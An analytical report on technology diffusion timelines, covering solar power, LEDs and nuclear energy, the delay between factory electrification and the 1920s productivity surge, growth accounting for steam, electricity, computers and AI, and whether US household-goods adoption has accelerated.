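The researchers were surprised that the car took 69 years to become "widespread", since Americans adopted cars quickly in the early twentieth century. The figure is high because "widespread" is defined relative to a technology's own later peak. The United States had 258 million household vehicles in 2014 and first reached a fifth of that number in 1954. Population and incomes grew throughout the century, which raised the peak and so moved the "widespread" date later.

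For a technology that is still growing, Gross and colleagues used the latest figure as the peak. They acknowledged that this makes such technologies look faster than obsolete ones whose true peak is known. German solar capacity has kept growing, so the same rule would now give a date later than 2009.

The 2015 review had defined "widespread" differently. A new way of generating electricity counted as widespread once it supplied 20 percent of a country's electricity, and a replacement product once it overtook the product it replaced. The median time for electricity generation was 50 years under the old definition and 43 years under the new one.

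The median of 32 years also includes LED lights, which were invented in 1992 and entered the market in 2002 but had not become widespread in Britain by 2016. Gross and colleagues recorded 24 years for them, but the true figure must be higher, so the median is somewhere between 32 and 39 years.

Products that replaced something similar took a median of 27 years, against 35.5 for products that created a new market. This agrees in direction with Bento and Wilson's result, but the evidence is thin. Only four products created new markets, and two of them, cash machines and video recorders, took no longer than the typical replacement. The other two, the car and the early television set, were slower, but they are also the oldest inventions in the sample, so their age could explain the difference equally well.

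### Solar cells

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, uses an earlier end point, 1 percent of a national market. Its timeline for solar power starts in 1954, when Bell Laboratories demonstrated a silicon cell. According to the IEA's *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario* (2020), solar cells took about 30 years to reach the market and another 25 to supply 1 percent of a country's electricity. Spain reached that share first, closely followed by Germany in 2008. Counting back 25 years from Germany's date puts market entry at about 1983.

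That date is uncertain. Elsewhere the IEA says Germany took "about 20 years" to reach 1 percent, which would put market entry at about 1988. Gross and colleagues put it in 1991 because they counted only commercial installations that supplied the grid.

People were also buying solar cells well before any of these dates. Satellites used them first, then wristwatches and pocket calculators, and later lighthouses and holiday homes far from a power line. Electricity for the grid became the main market only in the 1990s. Manufacturers gained experience in the decades after 1954 by selling to customers who would pay a high price for a little power, so those decades were not simply a delay.

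The starting point could also be much earlier. The IEA's *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation* dates the discovery of the photovoltaic effect, by which light produces an electric current, to the late 1830s and the first solar cell to the 1880s.

| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First solar cell, 1880s | 1 percent of world electricity, 2015 | about 130 years |
| Silicon cell, 1954 | 1 percent of world electricity, 2015 | 61 years |
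| Silicon cell, 1954 | 1 percent of German electricity, 2008 | 54 years |
| Silicon cell, 1954 | Commercial supply to the German grid, 1991 | 37 years |
| Commercial supply to the German grid, 1991 | 1 percent of German electricity, 2008 | 17 years |

Solar power has since become cheap enough to compete without the special uses that once sustained it. About 80 percent of the world's solar and wind generation now costs less than coal or gas power, according to the IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels* (2026). The comparison uses levelized cost, which spreads the cost of building and running a plant over all the electricity it produces. It leaves out the cost of backup for when the sun isn't shining. The market for clean energy technologies has grown by 20 percent a year since 2015, or about sixfold in ten years, to nearly $1.2 trillion.

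WIPO's *Diffusion of clean technologies* (2026) reports that clean technologies spread little outside rich countries and China until the early 2020s, when surplus Chinese production made solar panels more affordable in places such as Africa. A forecaster who stopped measuring when solar power reached a 1 percent share, in 2008 or 2015, would have missed most of its growth.

### LED lights and nuclear power

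According to the IEA, LED lights reached the British market 10 years after their first prototype, and French nuclear power took 18 years. These figures agree with the dates in Gross and colleagues' paper, but they don't independently confirm them because the IEA used that paper as a source. The IEA also took the paper's range of 20 to almost 70 years and described it as the time to reach 1 percent of a national market, whereas in the paper it is the time to reach 20 percent of peak use. German solar power reached these two thresholds only a year apart, but Danish wind power reached them nine years apart (1988 and 1997).

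When LEDs reached a 1 percent market share depends on which lights are counted. Energize Weekly (2020), an energy trade newsletter, reported from the IEA's figures that LEDs took 10 years on the market to reach that share, which would be in 2012. Gross and colleagues found that LEDs made up 0.6 percent of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. Both figures could be right, because the notes in the IEA's *Special Report on Clean Energy Innovation* define the market as lighting in all buildings, and shops and offices may have switched before households did.

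Nuclear power's 18 years run from 1941 to 1959. Bento and Wilson identify the first prototype as an experimental reactor in Idaho in 1951, and counting from that date would shorten the period to eight years. French nuclear power then reached 1 percent of the market very quickly, since WIPO puts the total time from prototype to that share at under 20 years.

The size of a reactor helps explain this. A few reactors can supply 1 percent of a country's electricity, whereas solar power needs a vast number of panels to do the same. Once technologies are ready for sale, an end point based on market share therefore favors those that come in large units.

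### What slows a technology down

The IEA nevertheless argues that small units help a technology develop faster. Engineers can build and test a battery or a solar panel quickly, factories can make them in large numbers, and makers can apply what they learn from each model to the next. A large power plant ties up far more money in each attempt, and the builder often has to adapt it to its site. French nuclear plants became more expensive in some periods, partly because the supply chain was difficult to standardize from one project to the next.

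This is plausible, but the historical dates give it only mixed support. Bento and Wilson found no clear effect of unit size. Of the four generating technologies that Gross and colleagues studied, solar power has the smallest units and took the longest. A possible explanation is that small units speed up growth and cost reduction once customers exist, but cannot create a market for a product that is still too expensive.

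Long-lived equipment also slows the spread of new ways to generate electricity, since owners rarely scrap a power station that still works. Missing infrastructure can be a greater obstacle, because a technology may have to wait for others to be ready. Capturing carbon dioxide from a factory's chimney achieves little without pipelines and somewhere to store the gas. Electric cars can at least use existing roads and grids. In Norway, cars with lithium-ion batteries went from market entry to 1 percent of the cars on the road in six years, although this followed nearly two decades of attempts with other types of battery.

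### Can policy shorten the wait?

Government policy has both shortened and lengthened these intervals. The IEA credits public research and state orders for the rapid growth of French nuclear power, and efficiency rules for the early adoption of LEDs. A European restriction on burning gas for electricity, in force from 1975 to 1990, helped delay efficient gas turbines in Britain. After it ended, the turbines went from market entry to widespread use in five years. WIPO reports that American tariffs on imported solar panels raised domestic prices by about 10 percent relative to other markets after 2014 and by 20 percent after 2018, and that Americans installed fewer panels as a result.

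Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, has used examples such as French nuclear power to argue that energy transitions need not be slow. As Gross and colleagues recount, Arnulf Grubler and others replied that his fast cases were mostly substitutes for existing products, offered users obvious benefits, or had already matured elsewhere. Solar power in the Philippines supports the last point. The country took only about 10 years to get 1 percent of its electricity from solar, roughly half as long as Germany on the IEA's lower figure, because it could buy panels whose price earlier customers had helped bring down. Subsidies in one country can therefore speed adoption in another, so a later adopter's speed is a poor guide to how long the first country will need.

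Pushing an energy technology too early can waste money. Bento and Wilson cite the American programs for breeder reactors and synthetic fuels in the early 1980s, and the attempts in Germany and the Netherlands to build much larger wind turbines before engineers had enough experience with small ones. These few examples can't show how often such efforts fail.

Gross and colleagues concluded that governments should not rely mainly on research into breakthroughs, because the results may come too late to help limit climate change. They wanted governments to keep supporting technologies already on sale or close to it. Their dates support the warning about time but are little evidence of which kind of spending works best, since nearly all the technologies they studied had both research and some help reaching the market.

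The IEA's scenario for cutting emissions assumes that strong policy will bring small, modular technologies to market within 12 to 14 years of an early prototype. Solar cells and lithium-ion batteries for cars each took around 30 years. The agency also tracks a large number of clean technologies as they develop, including many that may never succeed, so its data are much less skewed toward successes than the historical studies. The IEA reports that only 3 percent of these technologies moved up two steps in maturity between 2020 and 2025. It considers dependable demand from buyers the main factor in moving a technology from its first commercial-scale version to wide use.

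## Electric motors in factories: from installation to productivity

Energy researchers usually measure the time until a technology reaches a certain share of its market. Economists often prefer a later endpoint, when the technology has made an economy more productive. In the classic example, American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

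Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labor and capital together, so it rises when a firm produces more with the same workers and equipment.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, or electric generator. Edison developed his lamp in 1879, and David dates the first central power stations to 1881. But in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery, and only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50 percent.

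The starting date is uncertain by about a year, which makes little difference to a delay of almost forty years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* dates the country's first commercial central station, on Pearl Street in New York, to September 4, 1882.

### From one engine to many motors

In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the energy analyst Warren Devine used the reports of engineers and factory owners to trace what happened between the installation of electric motors and the rise in productivity. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned steel or iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. If the engine failed, the whole factory could stop.

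Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower went on sale in 1885. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw power from a distant waterfall, but work inside changed little.

During the 1890s some factories adopted "group drive", dividing their machines into groups that each had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. Managers could switch off one workshop while another worked late, and architects no longer had to plan the building around one line of shafts. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of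 production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of those costs.

Before 1900, a few manufacturers went further and gave each machine its own motor. This "unit drive" often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load. A shared motor could be smaller than the individual motors combined, since the machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once.

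Unit drive paid for itself mainly by changing how people worked. Managers could arrange machines in the order of production, so workers carried materials less. With no shafts overhead, cranes could move heavy parts anywhere in the building, and lamps and skylights could light the work properly. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a firm could add a wing without rehanging shafts. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the old system.

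F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarizing what manufacturers had told engineering societies, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to report them. But the main benefits were public knowledge almost two decades before they appeared in the figures for manufacturing as a whole.

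### Shares of power and the surge of the 1920s

The next table sets Devine's figures for electric drive beside two measures of productivity from his data, rebased to 100 in 1899.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 percent | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25 percent | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53 percent | 128 | 70 |
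| 1929 | 78 percent | 220 | 107 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 percent and output per unit of capital fell. In the next decade the electric share rose by about as many percentage points, but output per hour rose by 72 percent. The number of motors alone therefore does not explain the surge.

Devine reports that output per hour grew 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year from 1919 to 1953. The second figure averages a brief surge of 5.6 percent a year from 1919 to 1929 with slower growth of 2.1 percent a year from 1929 to 1953.

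David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found a similar break in manufacturing TFP. Its growth rose from less than 1 percent a year over about three decades to more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. The end of World War I doesn't seem to explain the break, because labor productivity also grew much faster in the 1920s than it had from 1899 to 1914. TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the break didn't come from a few booming industries. The exception, transportation equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade.

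The electric share is an imperfect measure of how far factories had changed. It counts a large motor turning old shafts the same as hundreds of small ones, and nobody at the time counted factories by type of drive. Devine inferred that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the main form only after the First World War. Engineers were still debating its merits in 1926, and toolmakers had been slow to redesign their machines around motors.

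Unit drive also inflates the electric share, because it needs much more motor capacity for the same work. Suppose steam engines and group motors each have 100 horsepower of capacity. If individual motors totaling 600 horsepower replace the group motors, the electric share rises from 50 to 86 percent, although electricity does no more work than before. This probably explains some of the rise after 1919, but non-electric capacity also fell by nearly a third in the 1920s, so motors did replace a good deal of steam.

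### Why the gains took so long

Electricity was expensive or unavailable in many places until utilities built large power stations and long transmission lines. The share of factories' motor capacity that ran on bought electricity rose from 36 percent in 1909 to 57 percent in 1919. David and Wright find that electrification sped up only after 1914–1917, when the price of bought electricity fell substantially in real terms.

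One explanation for the delay in productivity gains from electric motors emphasizes the existing factories. A multistory mill with a working steam engine was still worth running, and its owner would have lost money by replacing it early. Adding motors to an old building brought only part of the benefit. The investment boom of the 1920s allowed firms to build new single-story plants, where materials could flow in a line from one machine to the next.

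Labor had also become more expensive. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war interrupted it and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 then closed it off. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and trying to keep workers longer. David and Wright treat this as a largely independent cause that coincided with electrification.

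David and Wright tried to separate the causes of the 1920s acceleration in manufacturing TFP growth by comparing industries. Those that adopted unit drive more widely had larger gains in TFP growth. From this pattern, David and Wright estimated that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth, about half of the acceleration. The estimate could be too high if the industries that installed the most motors were also building new plants for other reasons.

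TFP in British manufacturing grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1873 to 1913 and by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937. Electrification was again an important cause of the faster growth. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British manufacturers caught up quickly because they could copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out. Yet British productivity never grew as fast as American productivity had in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American managers and high schools had prepared workers better for the new factories.

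### Growth accounting

Growth accounting estimates how much of an economy's growth came from a particular technology. In its simplest form:

contribution = (share of national income × growth of the technology's capital) + productivity gains in making or supplying it

The income share is what the owners of the equipment earn from it, and it measures how much the equipment matters to the economy. For British steam engines between 1870 and 1910, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives a share of 2.2 percent and growth in horsepower per worker of 3.9 percent a year. The calculation is:

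0.022 × 3.9 + 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14 percentage points a year

The 0.05 figure comes from the falling cost of steam power. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. The saving on the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 was worth 1.84 percent of national income, or about 0.05 percent a year over the forty years.

Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian, had already used this method to compare steam, electricity and computers. All three are general-purpose technologies, meaning that they are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. These are the results of Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, where "computers" includes software and communications equipment:

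| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| Computers, United States | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
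| Computers, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

In the period when Solow made his remark, computers were already adding 0.69 percentage points a year to growth, more than steam ever did. The later paper, which follows steam to 1910 and includes railways, puts steam's peak contribution at 0.38 points a year, in 1850–1870. Crafts therefore thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon.

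The formula helps explain the difference. Computer hardware earned only 1 percent of American income in 1974–1990, less than half the share of British steam engines in 1870–1910, but its stock grew by 28.8 percent a year, far faster than steam capacity. Multiplying hardware's income share by its growth rate gives 0.29 percentage points from hardware alone.

The contributions of computers and electricity are closer than they appear in the table. About 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 points in the 1920s are "spillovers", the gains from reorganizing factories, and without them its contribution falls to about 0.3 points. Crafts derived the spillovers from David and Wright's estimate for unit drive. The computer figures include no spillovers because nobody had measured them convincingly.

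The computer estimates use prices adjusted for quality, so a faster machine at the same price counts as more capital. No such prices exist for early motors or steam engines. Crafts estimated that without this adjustment the computer figures before 1995 would fall by nearly 0.2 points, to about electricity's level in 1899–1929. But that electricity figure is probably too high, because he had to use shares of capital from 1925, when electrical equipment was already common.

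Growth accounting also doesn't estimate how much poorer a country would have been without the technology. If British mill owners had not bought steam engines, they would have spent some of the money on waterwheels or other equipment, which would have produced something too.

### When did the electricity and computer eras begin?

According to Crafts, steam had its large effect on British growth about 80 years after James Watt's engine of 1769, and electricity had its effect on American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. The published article, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the delay for steam at about a hundred years. The two figures are compatible because steam's strongest period, 1850–1870, began 81 years after Watt's patent and ended 101 years after it.

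These delays are measured from an invention or a first sale. *General Purpose Technologies*, a 2005 survey by the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, instead starts an era when the technology reaches a share of about 1 percent in the median industry, and ends it when the spread levels off. By this rule, the electricity era in the United States ran from 1894 to 1930, and the computer era began in 1971 and had not ended when they wrote.

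Their rule changes the comparison between the two technologies. Suppose the payoff from electricity began in 1919 and the payoff from computers began in 1996, when American labor productivity growth rose from about 1.5 to 2.4 percent a year.

| Start of the clock | Electricity's wait until 1919 | Computers' wait until 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent share in the median industry (1894 and 1971) | 25 years | 25 years |
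| First commercial supply or sale (1882 and 1951) | 37 years | 45 years |

Electricity and computers took equally long when measured from Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting dates, but computers were slower when measured from Pearl Street and the first commercial computers. Computers look faster only by Crafts's measure, the size of their contribution in the early decades. The end dates are also not quite equivalent, since the 1919 date refers to manufacturing and the 1996 date to almost the whole business economy.

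The end date of an era is equally a matter of choice. If the electricity era ended when motors accounted for half of factory power, it would end in about 1919, just as productivity began to surge. An economist comparing growth inside and outside the era would then conclude that electricity coincided with slow growth and that prosperity came afterward.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure investment, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must also redesign its work, train its staff and develop new products. This takes labor and money, but national accounts mostly don't count the result as output or capital.

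For example, suppose a factory's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The manager assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning the layout, and output falls to 90. Measured labor productivity drops by 10 percent, although the ten workers have produced something of lasting value. The next year all 100 go back to making goods, and the new layout lets them make 120 units. Productivity appears to jump by a third, partly because the redesign was not counted in the previous year's output. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

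The effect on growth rates depends on whether hidden investment is rising or falling. If the factory kept ten workers on redesign every year, measured productivity would stay too low, but its growth would be about right.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated the hidden investment that accompanied computers, partly from the stock market value of firms that owned them. When they included it, American TFP was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than in the official figures. But investors may also value a firm highly because it has little competition, which would make its hidden investment look larger than it was.

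The J-curve could explain some of the slow growth before 1919, when engineers were learning to use motors. But much of it has a simpler explanation, which is that few factories had much electricity in 1899 and few had unit drive even in 1909. David argued in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* that such explanations are compatible, and that a general-purpose technology is likely to bring both costly learning and a wait for supporting inventions.

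### Does AI face the same delay?

Some commentators infer from this history that AI will take decades to raise productivity. The newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* applies David's account to AI and warns that a new technology may at first seem to hurt productivity growth, while firms learn to use it. The usual reply is that software doesn't require rewiring buildings. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections needed for AI.

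Some of the causes of electricity's delay don't apply to AI, but others may. Firms can use AI without waiting for a local power station or writing off a multistory mill, but they may still need to change who does what and who checks it. An insurer that uses AI to draft letters but keeps the same four approvals for each one is like a mill that attached an electric motor to its old shafts.

About 18 years passed between Crocker's report on the gains from electric driving and the start of the productivity surge, but we can't tell from the record how much of that time reorganization alone took. Factories were also waiting for cheap power, redesigned machine tools and a reason to build new plants. Britain's rapid catch-up suggests that firms can reorganize faster once others have shown them how, which may matter more for later adopters of AI than for the first.

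The historians themselves were cautious about such comparisons. In the abstract of *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, David grants that the parallel has "many limitations" if taken very literally. David and Wright thought the history of electricity could show that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but denied that it could show that a surge in productivity must come, or when.

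Kishtainy (2025) writes in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that AI had contributed only modestly to productivity by the end of 2025. Kishtainy expects the effect to come after a shorter delay than with earlier general-purpose technologies, because the delay was shorter for computers than for steam. This is a reasonable guess, but it draws a trend from very few cases, and whether the delay was shorter for electricity or for computers depends on the dates chosen.

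Growth accounting would predict a modest contribution from a technology as young as AI. As a hypothetical example, if AI equipment and software earned 0.5 percent of national income and the stock grew by 40 percent a year, the contribution would be 0.2 percentage points a year, before any gains in producing AI or spillovers from using it. That would be hard to detect, because American labor productivity growth changed by almost a percentage point between the early and late 1990s. If the income share reached 3 percent while the stock kept growing at the same rate, the contribution would rise to an easily detectable 1.2 points.

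Weak aggregate productivity figures could therefore mean that the AI industry is still small, that firms are making large unmeasured investments in reorganization, or that AI helps less than its users think. Comparing industries, as David and Wright did for unit drive, would be more informative. If AI is raising productivity, growth should pick up most in industries that have reorganized their work around it. A surge in national productivity would be weaker evidence, because other causes can coincide with a new technology, as the end of mass immigration did in the 1920s.

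## Household goods in the United States: is adoption getting faster?

Economists have only a few general-purpose technologies to compare, but they have survey data on how many American homes owned each of dozens of household goods, in some cases covering more than a century. Measured adoption speed depends on when the count starts and what share of homes a product has to reach. These choices affect how far the data support the common conclusion that each generation of products spreads faster than the last.

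### The chart and the list

The most familiar evidence is a chart that the designer Nicholas Felton drew for the *New York Times* in February 2008. It shows the percentage of American households with various goods, from electricity, the telephone and the car to the cellphone and the internet. The newer curves mostly climb more steeply than the older ones. The chart illustrated an opinion article by Michael Cox and Richard Alm of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which the Cato Institute also published. Cox and Alm were writing about living standards and wanted to show that goods once found only in wealthy homes had reached most families, an argument that doesn't need exact dates.

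Other writers used the same kind of data to argue that adoption was speeding up. According to Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019), the car took 74 years to spread from about 10 to 90 percent of households, the telephone 66, the stove 54 and color television 19.

The underlying figures are hard to check. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024), an essay about the chart, traces it to a 1997 publication by Cox and Alm whose citations are vague. The essay uses a similar collection, Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2026), which credits "various sources". That collection also mixes measures, using adoption for computers but "access" for the internet. The curves are probably right in outline, but a difference of a year or two between products means little.

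The futurist Ray Kurzweil published a related list on the website for his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It gives the number of years each invention took to reach a quarter of the American population, and *The Economist* turned it into a chart in 2014, as Pew Research Center (2014) noted. *Accelerating rates of technology adoption* (2011) gives a version of these figures, with 46 years for electricity, 35 for the telephone, 16 for the personal computer, 13 for the cellphone and 7 for the internet.

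### Changing the start date

Kurzweil's list counts from different stages of development for different inventions, as Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* pointed out. It counts radio from an early experiment in 1897 and television from a public demonstration in 1926, but it counts the mobile phone and the internet from when the public could first get them, in 1983 and 1991. The internet's predecessor carried its first message between computers in 1969.

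Three of these technologies can be compared on the same basis using dates from *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999), which puts the launch of television in 1939 and the invention of the mobile phone in 1970. Television reached a quarter of homes in about 1951, assuming ownership rose steadily between the two nearest figures. The mobile phone reached a quarter of the population in 1996 and the internet in 1998, according to the list's own intervals.

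| Technology | Years to a quarter, as the list counts | Years from invention | Years from public availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 25 | 25 | 12 |
| Mobile phone | 13 | 26 | 13 |
| Internet | 7 | 29 | 7 |

In the first column, adoption time appears to halve with each new technology. Counting all three from invention removes the trend, and counting them from public availability shows faster adoption only for the internet. Radio spread at a comparable speed decades earlier. It went on sale in 1922, by Kohli and colleagues' dates, and was in roughly 40 percent of homes by 1930, so it passed a quarter of homes in less than eight years.

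A start date can also mislead by coming too late. In a 2013 *Harvard Business Review* article quoted by Reaction Wheel, Rita McGrath wrote that cellphones took five years or less to reach half of households. But if they took 13 years from 1983 to reach a quarter of the population, her count must leave out more than a decade of slow sales.

Even for a single product, the measured speed of adoption depends heavily on the start and end points chosen. The share of American homes with a television was 2 percent in 1949, 8 percent in 1950 and 59 percent in 1954.

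| Start | Years to 8 percent of homes | Years to 59 percent of homes |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration, 1926 | 24 | 28 |
| Launch, 1939 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 percent of homes, 1949 | 1 | 5 |

Starting from 1 percent of homes instead of 2 would add perhaps a year to the figure in the last row. Television took about three decades or about five years to reach most American homes, depending on the starting point. The ten years between launch and 2 percent ownership include the Second World War, so they are a poor measure of how much people wanted a set.

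### Changing the threshold

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI development, measures the trend in Felton's chart in *After the ChatGPT Moment*, which credits the chart jointly to Felton and Karl Hartig. It worked out how long each technology took to reach 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of households, and fitted a line for each threshold. The time to 70 percent fell from about 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to about 17 years for one introduced in 2000. The line for the time to 10 percent rose slightly, but there were too few technologies for the rise to mean much.

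Based on the fitted lines, a technology introduced in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10 percent of households. If that wait was about the same throughout the century, the climb from 10 to 70 percent shrank from roughly 32 years to 9, and all of the speedup would have come after the first 10 percent of households had bought the product.

High adoption thresholds include the households that are hardest to reach. In 1929, 68 percent of all American homes had electricity, compared with 85 percent of nonfarm homes. The time to reach 70 percent therefore depended largely on how quickly power lines were extended to the countryside. This also delayed the adoption of products that ran on electricity. Observational Epidemiology (2012), a statistics blog, estimates from the chart that radio reached nearly every home with electricity in about a decade. Gizmodo's figures suggest that about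 six in ten of those homes had a radio by 1930, so the estimate may be a little generous, but radio still spread very fast among homes with electricity.

Epoch AI warns that its fit includes only technologies that reached all four thresholds. Because the data end in 2005, recent products had less time to qualify, and this truncation bias also makes the line for 70 percent fall more steeply. The internet is excluded because it had not reached 70 percent by 2005.

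Epoch AI reports that the selection doesn't substantially change its conclusions. When it included every technology on the chart, the line for the time to reach 10 percent became flat. This is a useful check on that line, but it can't test the line for 70 percent, because a product that never reached 70 percent has no time to include.

The personal computer fits poorly with the claim that adoption has steadily accelerated. Reaction Wheel calculates that the computer took 9 years to go from 10 to 25 percent of households and another 15 to reach 75 percent, while radio took 6 years for each stage. The essay gives television 4 and 5 years for the same stages, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in television ownership from 8 to 59 percent of households between 1950 and 1954. If those ownership figures are right, television spread even faster than the essay calculates, and the gap between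 it and the computer is larger.

### The wait before takeoff

Sales of a new product often stay very low for years and then jump. Marketing researchers have studied this early period closely, because a company needs to know whether low sales mean failure or only a slow start. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) called the jump "takeoff" and found that sales rose by more than 400 percent on average at that point.

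Takeoff is the first year in which a product's percentage sales growth crosses a threshold. The threshold falls as the previous year's sales get larger, so a doubling of sales might count as takeoff from 500,000 units but not from 1,000.

For 16 products introduced after the Second World War, sales took off an average of six years after introduction, when an average of 1.7 percent of households had the product and the price had fallen to 63 percent of its original level. Lower prices attract more buyers, but higher sales also allow manufacturers to cut prices, and Golder and Tellis acknowledged that their model doesn't fully separate the two effects.

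Products introduced before the war had taken 18 years to take off. That would be a large speedup in exactly the stage where Epoch AI found none. Kohli and colleagues also found no speedup when they timed the wait from invention to substantial sales, which they called "incubation", for 32 American household products. They dated invention to the last patent before launch, and launch to the year when substantial sales data begin. The averages in this table come from their product-by-product figures:

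| Year of launch | Number of products | Invention to launch | Launch to peak sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1940 | 17 | 8.5 years | 24 years |
| 1940–1969 | 6 | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| 1970–1983 | 9 | 9.6 years | 9 years (5 products) |

The two studies start measuring from different events, so both could be right if companies became slower to put an invention on sale but buyers became quicker to respond. Differences in the samples may matter as much. Some of the prewar products had to find buyers during the Depression and the war. The mix of products also changed. In *Global Takeoff of New Products*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis studied 16 products in 31 countries and found that the time to takeoff differed substantially between "work" and "fun" products, as well as over time. A shift from washing machines to video games could therefore change the average even if buyers behaved as before.

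Felton's chart is a poor way to settle the question because it leaves out some of the early years, when few households owned a product. He started the microwave oven at roughly 1972, but Kohli and colleagues date its launch to 1955. It is still uncertain whether this early period has become shorter.

### The climb after takeoff

The evidence for a faster climb in adoption is better, although researchers disagreed about it for years. In 1980 Richard Olshavsky reported that newer household products were spreading faster than older ones. Barry Bayus challenged this in the 1990s. According to Kohli and colleagues, he found that the time from launch to peak sales had not decreased.

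In their figures, the average time from launch to peak sales fell from 24 years to 9. But the 9-year average leaves out the video recorder, the personal computer, the CD player and the cellphone, whose sales had not peaked when the data ended in 1992. Counting each of them from launch to 1992 gives an average of at least 11 years for the nine recent products. The true average must be higher, so the decrease is probably real but smaller than it appears.

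Kohli and colleagues also fitted the Bass model, a standard description of how products spread:

f / (1 − F) = p + qF

Here F is the share of eventual buyers who already have the product, and f is the share who buy it now. The left side is the rate at which the remaining buyers adopt it. The constant p is the part of this rate that doesn't depend on other people, and q measures how strongly the rate rises as more people own the product. Across the 32 products, q tended to be higher for later launches (correlation 0.50), while p had almost no relationship with launch year (−0.13). That fits Epoch AI's finding, since p matters most when few people own a product and q matters more later.

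The most thorough of these studies, *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte 2000), examined 31 electrical household products between 1923 and 1996. It fitted logistic curves to all of them together and estimated each product's ceiling and speed at the same time. A product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, while one that reached 5 percent in 1980 took an estimated 6.9 years. The logistic growth rate, k, therefore rose from about 0.32 to 0.64, or roughly 2 percent a year.

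Van den Bulte found that rising purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the type of product explained almost all the differences in adoption speed. Once he allowed for them, no trend over time remained. The acceleration happened, but it can be explained without supposing that people had become more eager for new things. A long period of stagnant incomes might have slowed or stopped it. However, incomes, demographics and the mix of products all changed together over the century, and their effects are hard to separate with only 31 products.

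He also found that products needing expensive infrastructure, such as radio, television and cellphones, spread faster than others once they had reached 5 percent of households. His measure leaves out the slower period before that point, when companies built many of the broadcasting stations or phone masts, so the finding is consistent with the idea that infrastructure slows adoption.

Personal computers were another of his fast products, although they spread more slowly than radio and television in Reaction Wheel's figures. The difference may arise because his model underestimated the share of households that would eventually own a computer. Computers went on sale in 1975 and took 24 years to rise from 10 to 75 percent of households, so they can't have reached 75 percent before 1999, three years after his data end. If the model estimated a final share well below 75 percent, computers would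 appear to have got most of the way there quickly. The same problem could exaggerate the speed of other products that were still spreading in 1996.

### How much of the speedup is real?

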